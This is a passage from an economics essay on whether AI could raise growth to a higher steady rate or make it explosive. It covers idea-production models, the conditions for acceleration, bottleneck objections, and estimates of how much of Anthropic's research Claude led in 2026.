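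In medicine the delay comes after the discovery. Insilico Medicine announced in September 2026 that it had given rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI, to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial. Insilico calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug found with generative AI. Phase 3 is normally the last stage of testing before a company applies for approval, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Seven years after Cockburn and his coauthors wrote about Atomwise, drugs found with generative AI are still in trials.

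In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) write that AI tools already appear to be speeding up research and development. They cite the Navier–Stokes proof, the use of AI coding tools in AI research, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and predates ChatGPT. But they judge AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth so far to be small. They attribute most of the recent rise in US productivity growth to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Their assessment is consistent with the total gain of 0.25% to 0.4% implied by Korinek and colleagues' figures for mid-2026.

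Carollo and colleagues still think large and persistent effects on productivity are likely. This is only partly independent support for Baily's view, because they rely on his work with Byrne, Kane and Soto for the argument that AI is a general-purpose technology, and they thank Byrne for comments. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, before the autumn proofs.

The claim about research could be true even if AI has had only a small effect on national productivity. Even if AI had already made everyone behind innovation 20% more productive, annual growth would rise by only 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points under the 2023 essay's rule, and only after companies had put the new discoveries to use. Productivity growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next.

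## From faster growth to explosive growth

AI can make researchers more productive. If they also use it to improve AI itself, each round of progress might speed up the next. Forecasters often mix up three claims about what would follow. One is that growth moves to a higher rate and stays there. A stronger claim is that growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising. The most extreme is that growth rises so fast that output becomes infinite on a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Real output can't be infinite, so a model that predicts a singularity must become inaccurate before that date.

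The table gives an example of each. In the middle case, the growth rate itself grows by 2% a year.

| Years from now | Higher steady growth | Explosive growth without a singularity | Growth leading to a singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 50 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 4.0% |
| 90 | 2.4% | 12.1% | 20% |
| 99 | 2.4% | 14.5% | 200% |
| 100 | 2.4% | 14.8% | infinite |

In the 2023 essay, Baily and colleagues mainly argue for higher steady growth. Only their remark that AI improving AI might raise "the growth rate of the growth rate" concerns explosive growth. They also discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any cognitive task as well as a skilled person. They write that if machines could replace people across a wide range of tasks, there might be a "growth take-off" while the value of labour declines, and that AGI could be very dangerous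 if its goals conflicted with human ones. Their calculations include neither AI improving AI nor AGI.

### The condition for acceleration

In the idea production function, growth equals δ(qL)^λ / A^(1−φ). Suppose that research effort, qL, now depends on technology, so that every 1% rise in A raises effort by κ%. The top of the fraction then grows in line with A^(λκ) and the bottom in line with A^(1−φ). Growth speeds up if the top rises faster:

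λκ > 1 − φ

Jones and his coauthors found a value of 3 for (1−φ)/λ in American data, so κ has to be above 3. Each doubling of technology would then have to increase research effort more than eightfold. If κ is below 3, growth slows unless something else adds to research effort.

Growth can accelerate slowly even above the threshold. The table's path to a singularity, which assumes that κ is 3.5 and λ is 1, takes a century. It would take 50 years if κ were 4 and 500 years if κ were 3.1.

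### Automating production and automating research

Trammell and Korinek find that automating production is the surer way to explosive growth. At present, a company that keeps buying machines runs short of people to work with them. If machines could do all the work, including building more machines, output could grow as fast as machines could multiply. Better technology would let them multiply faster, so growth would keep accelerating even if technology improved at today's steady pace.

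Automating research alone has a less certain effect. In their model, the stock of machines grows in line with technology while people still do the rest of the economy's work, so κ equals 1, a third of what explosive growth requires.

Growth could still speed up temporarily. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips had been doubling every ten months. The virtual researchers might work out how to automate production, which would make the temporary acceleration permanent.

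If machines do all the research and part of the production, κ equals 1/(1−α), where α is capital's share of income from production. κ is 1.5 at today's share of about a third, and exceeds 3 only when the share is above two thirds. If machines also do all the production, the model reaches a singularity no matter how quickly ideas get harder to find. Scarce natural resources could eventually slow growth, but they account for less than 5% of income today, so Trammell and Korinek expect a long period of acceleration first.

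They are less sure than the 2023 essay that labour would lose value. Workers' share of income would fall towards zero, but wages could rise if people remained even slightly useful alongside machines, because each worker would have so many machines to work with.

### Partial automation

Korinek has since worked on a model in which AI does only some of the work. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents this model, in which advances in one research sector help the others. AI workers are programs running on chips, so better chips and software increase the number that a given budget can support. Those workers then help improve chips and software further. They also raise the economy's output, and some of the extra income pays for more chips and research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together are stronger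 than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues state the condition more simply in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*: each dollar spent on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output. This depends on labour's share of income, how quickly returns to research diminish in each sector, and the share of tasks that AI performs there.

As a simplified calculation, suppose AI does a fraction f of the tasks in every sector, so that 1% more AI workers adds f% to the available labour. The table shows the eventual effects, using a return to research of 1/3 for technology in general, 5 for chips and 1 for software. The software figure is cautious, since Trammell and Korinek put it above 1.

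| What the extra AI workers improve | Resulting increase in AI workers |
|---|---|
| Production, which pays for more chips | f% |
| General technology, which raises output and pays for more chips | f/3% |
| The efficiency of chips | 5f% |
| The efficiency of software | f% |
| Total | 7.33f% |

If the total is above 1%, each increase in AI workers leads to a larger increase. This happens once f exceeds about 14%. The full model gives a threshold of 13%, and automating 8% of tasks is enough to double long-run growth.

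Most of this comes from chips. If research on chips had the same return as research in general, the threshold in the simplified calculation would be 37.5%. The high figure for chips is based on Moore's law and, as Trammell and Korinek point out, assumes that chip designers gained nothing from progress in other industries. If they did benefit, chip research is less productive than it looks. Baily and his coauthors also warn that computing will not necessarily keep getting cheaper. *Generative AI at the crossroads* notes that the features on leading chips shrank by 30% with each generation until 2003, but much more slowly afterwards.

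In the most striking simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and the economy reaches a singularity within six years. In the simplified arithmetic, software research contributes 1 and the other sectors contribute 0.32, which adds up to 1.32. If the return to software research were 0.6 instead of 1, the total would be 0.92 and there would be no explosion. Trammell and Korinek note that the software estimate is uncertain because it comes "before accounting for spillovers and other inputs". For instance, if progress also depended on data from the wider economy, adding virtual researchers would help less.

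Davidson and colleagues call the simulation illustrative. It shows what could happen once AI can do this much of the work, but does not predict when AI will reach that point.

### The bottleneck objection

The simulation also assumes that plenty of work on some tasks can make up for a shortage on others. If AI does 13% of tasks, increasing the number of AI workers a million times would multiply total labour input by about six. A sceptic would say this is far too generous, because a million programs writing code can't replace the engineers needed to build a chip factory.

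In the Aghion, Jones and Jones model behind Clancy's example, tasks are harder to substitute for one another, so the tasks that are hardest to improve hold back progress. In the extreme case, where the economy needs every task in fixed proportions, even an unlimited number of AI workers doing 13% of tasks would raise output by only 15%, because people would still do the other 87%. With somewhat easier substitution (an elasticity of 0.5), the limit is 32%. Each additional AI worker adds less than the one before, so the boost to growth fades.

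Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks matter but argue that AI can overcome them if it takes over new tasks fast enough. Trammell and Korinek describe how this could work. If the range of tasks machines can do expands faster than the supply of machines, there are too few machines to do them all, so people still do some of them. An extra machine can then directly replace human labour, and growth proceeds as though machines could do everything.

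The reply works mathematically, but it makes the 13% threshold much less impressive. With serious bottlenecks, AI would have to keep taking over tasks beyond that threshold, including physical work and the slow testing that drugs require. The disagreement is therefore largely about how quickly AI can learn the tasks that people still do, which the model takes as given.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined a wider range of objections in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), where "explosive" means growth about ten times faster than today's. The nine objections included regulation, the difficulty of aligning AI with human goals, and physical limits on production. Erdil and Besiroglu thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

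Some economists who expect AI to become extremely capable still doubt that explosive growth will follow soon. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. That baseline is close to the forecast in the 2023 essay's chart, which looked very optimistic at the time and implies productivity growth of about 4.2% a year over the first decade, when both channels operate.

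### Where the essay's authors stand now

Baily's later work gives AGI a small role. In *Generative AI at the crossroads*, he and his coauthors argue that showing that AGI is technically feasible would not be enough to raise productivity. They compare it to turning lead into gold, which is possible but far too expensive to be worthwhile. A useful forecast also has to include when a technology will be practical, and such predictions have a poor record. In 1960 the economist Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to replace people in every function within organisations well before 1985.

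Baily and his coauthors conclude that one can forecast generative AI's effect on productivity without knowing when AGI will arrive. That seems reasonable for the next few years, but much less so for a forecast covering several decades, in which AGI could matter more than any other factor. AGI is also less important as a threshold in the 2026 model than their discussion suggests. If the model's assumptions hold, partial automation is enough for explosive growth, so even someone who doubts that AGI is near should consider that possibility.

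Korinek now studies much faster growth than the essay's chart showed. In the most extreme of three scenarios from Korinek and colleagues, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In the most modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. The scenarios end in 2030, so they don't show whether growth would keep accelerating.

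Brynjolfsson's position is less clear. He worked with Korinek and Ajay Agrawal on *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026), a book from the National Bureau of Economic Research. In July 2026 his lab at Stanford published a statement warning that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", as ABC7 San Francisco reported in *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Hundreds of economists signed it, Korinek among the first. Brynjolfsson clearly takes radical change seriously, but a person can believe AI will become much more powerful without expecting explosive growth.

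### How much AI research AI already does

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from the companies building it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is far from independent, since it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. But even if the true August figure were half as high, the increase over six months would be large.

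Claude's judgement about research has also improved. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test in which Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing a good next step is an important part of research, but it is easier than running a whole project, where one bad choice can waste weeks.

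The effect on overall speed is smaller. Anthropic said in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This is about what one would expect if bottlenecks matter. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be 35% faster. The Decoder reports that code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic because people still have to do it.

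Research is also unusually easy to automate at an AI company, since much of the work happens on computers. Korinek and his coauthors' starting values for mid-2026 imply that people use AI for only about 1.4% of tasks across the whole economy. This is roughly a tenth of the 13% threshold, even if every task that AI helps with is counted as fully automated.

National statistics show no sign of an explosion either. Trammell and Korinek cite tests by the economist William Nordhaus, who looked for changes that should precede one, such as a rising growth rate and a rapidly growing share of computers in the capital stock. He found none, and updating the tests to 2025 gives the same result. But they add that if AI research starts to accelerate itself, most of the early progress would happen inside AI companies, so there might be very little warning in the growth figures.
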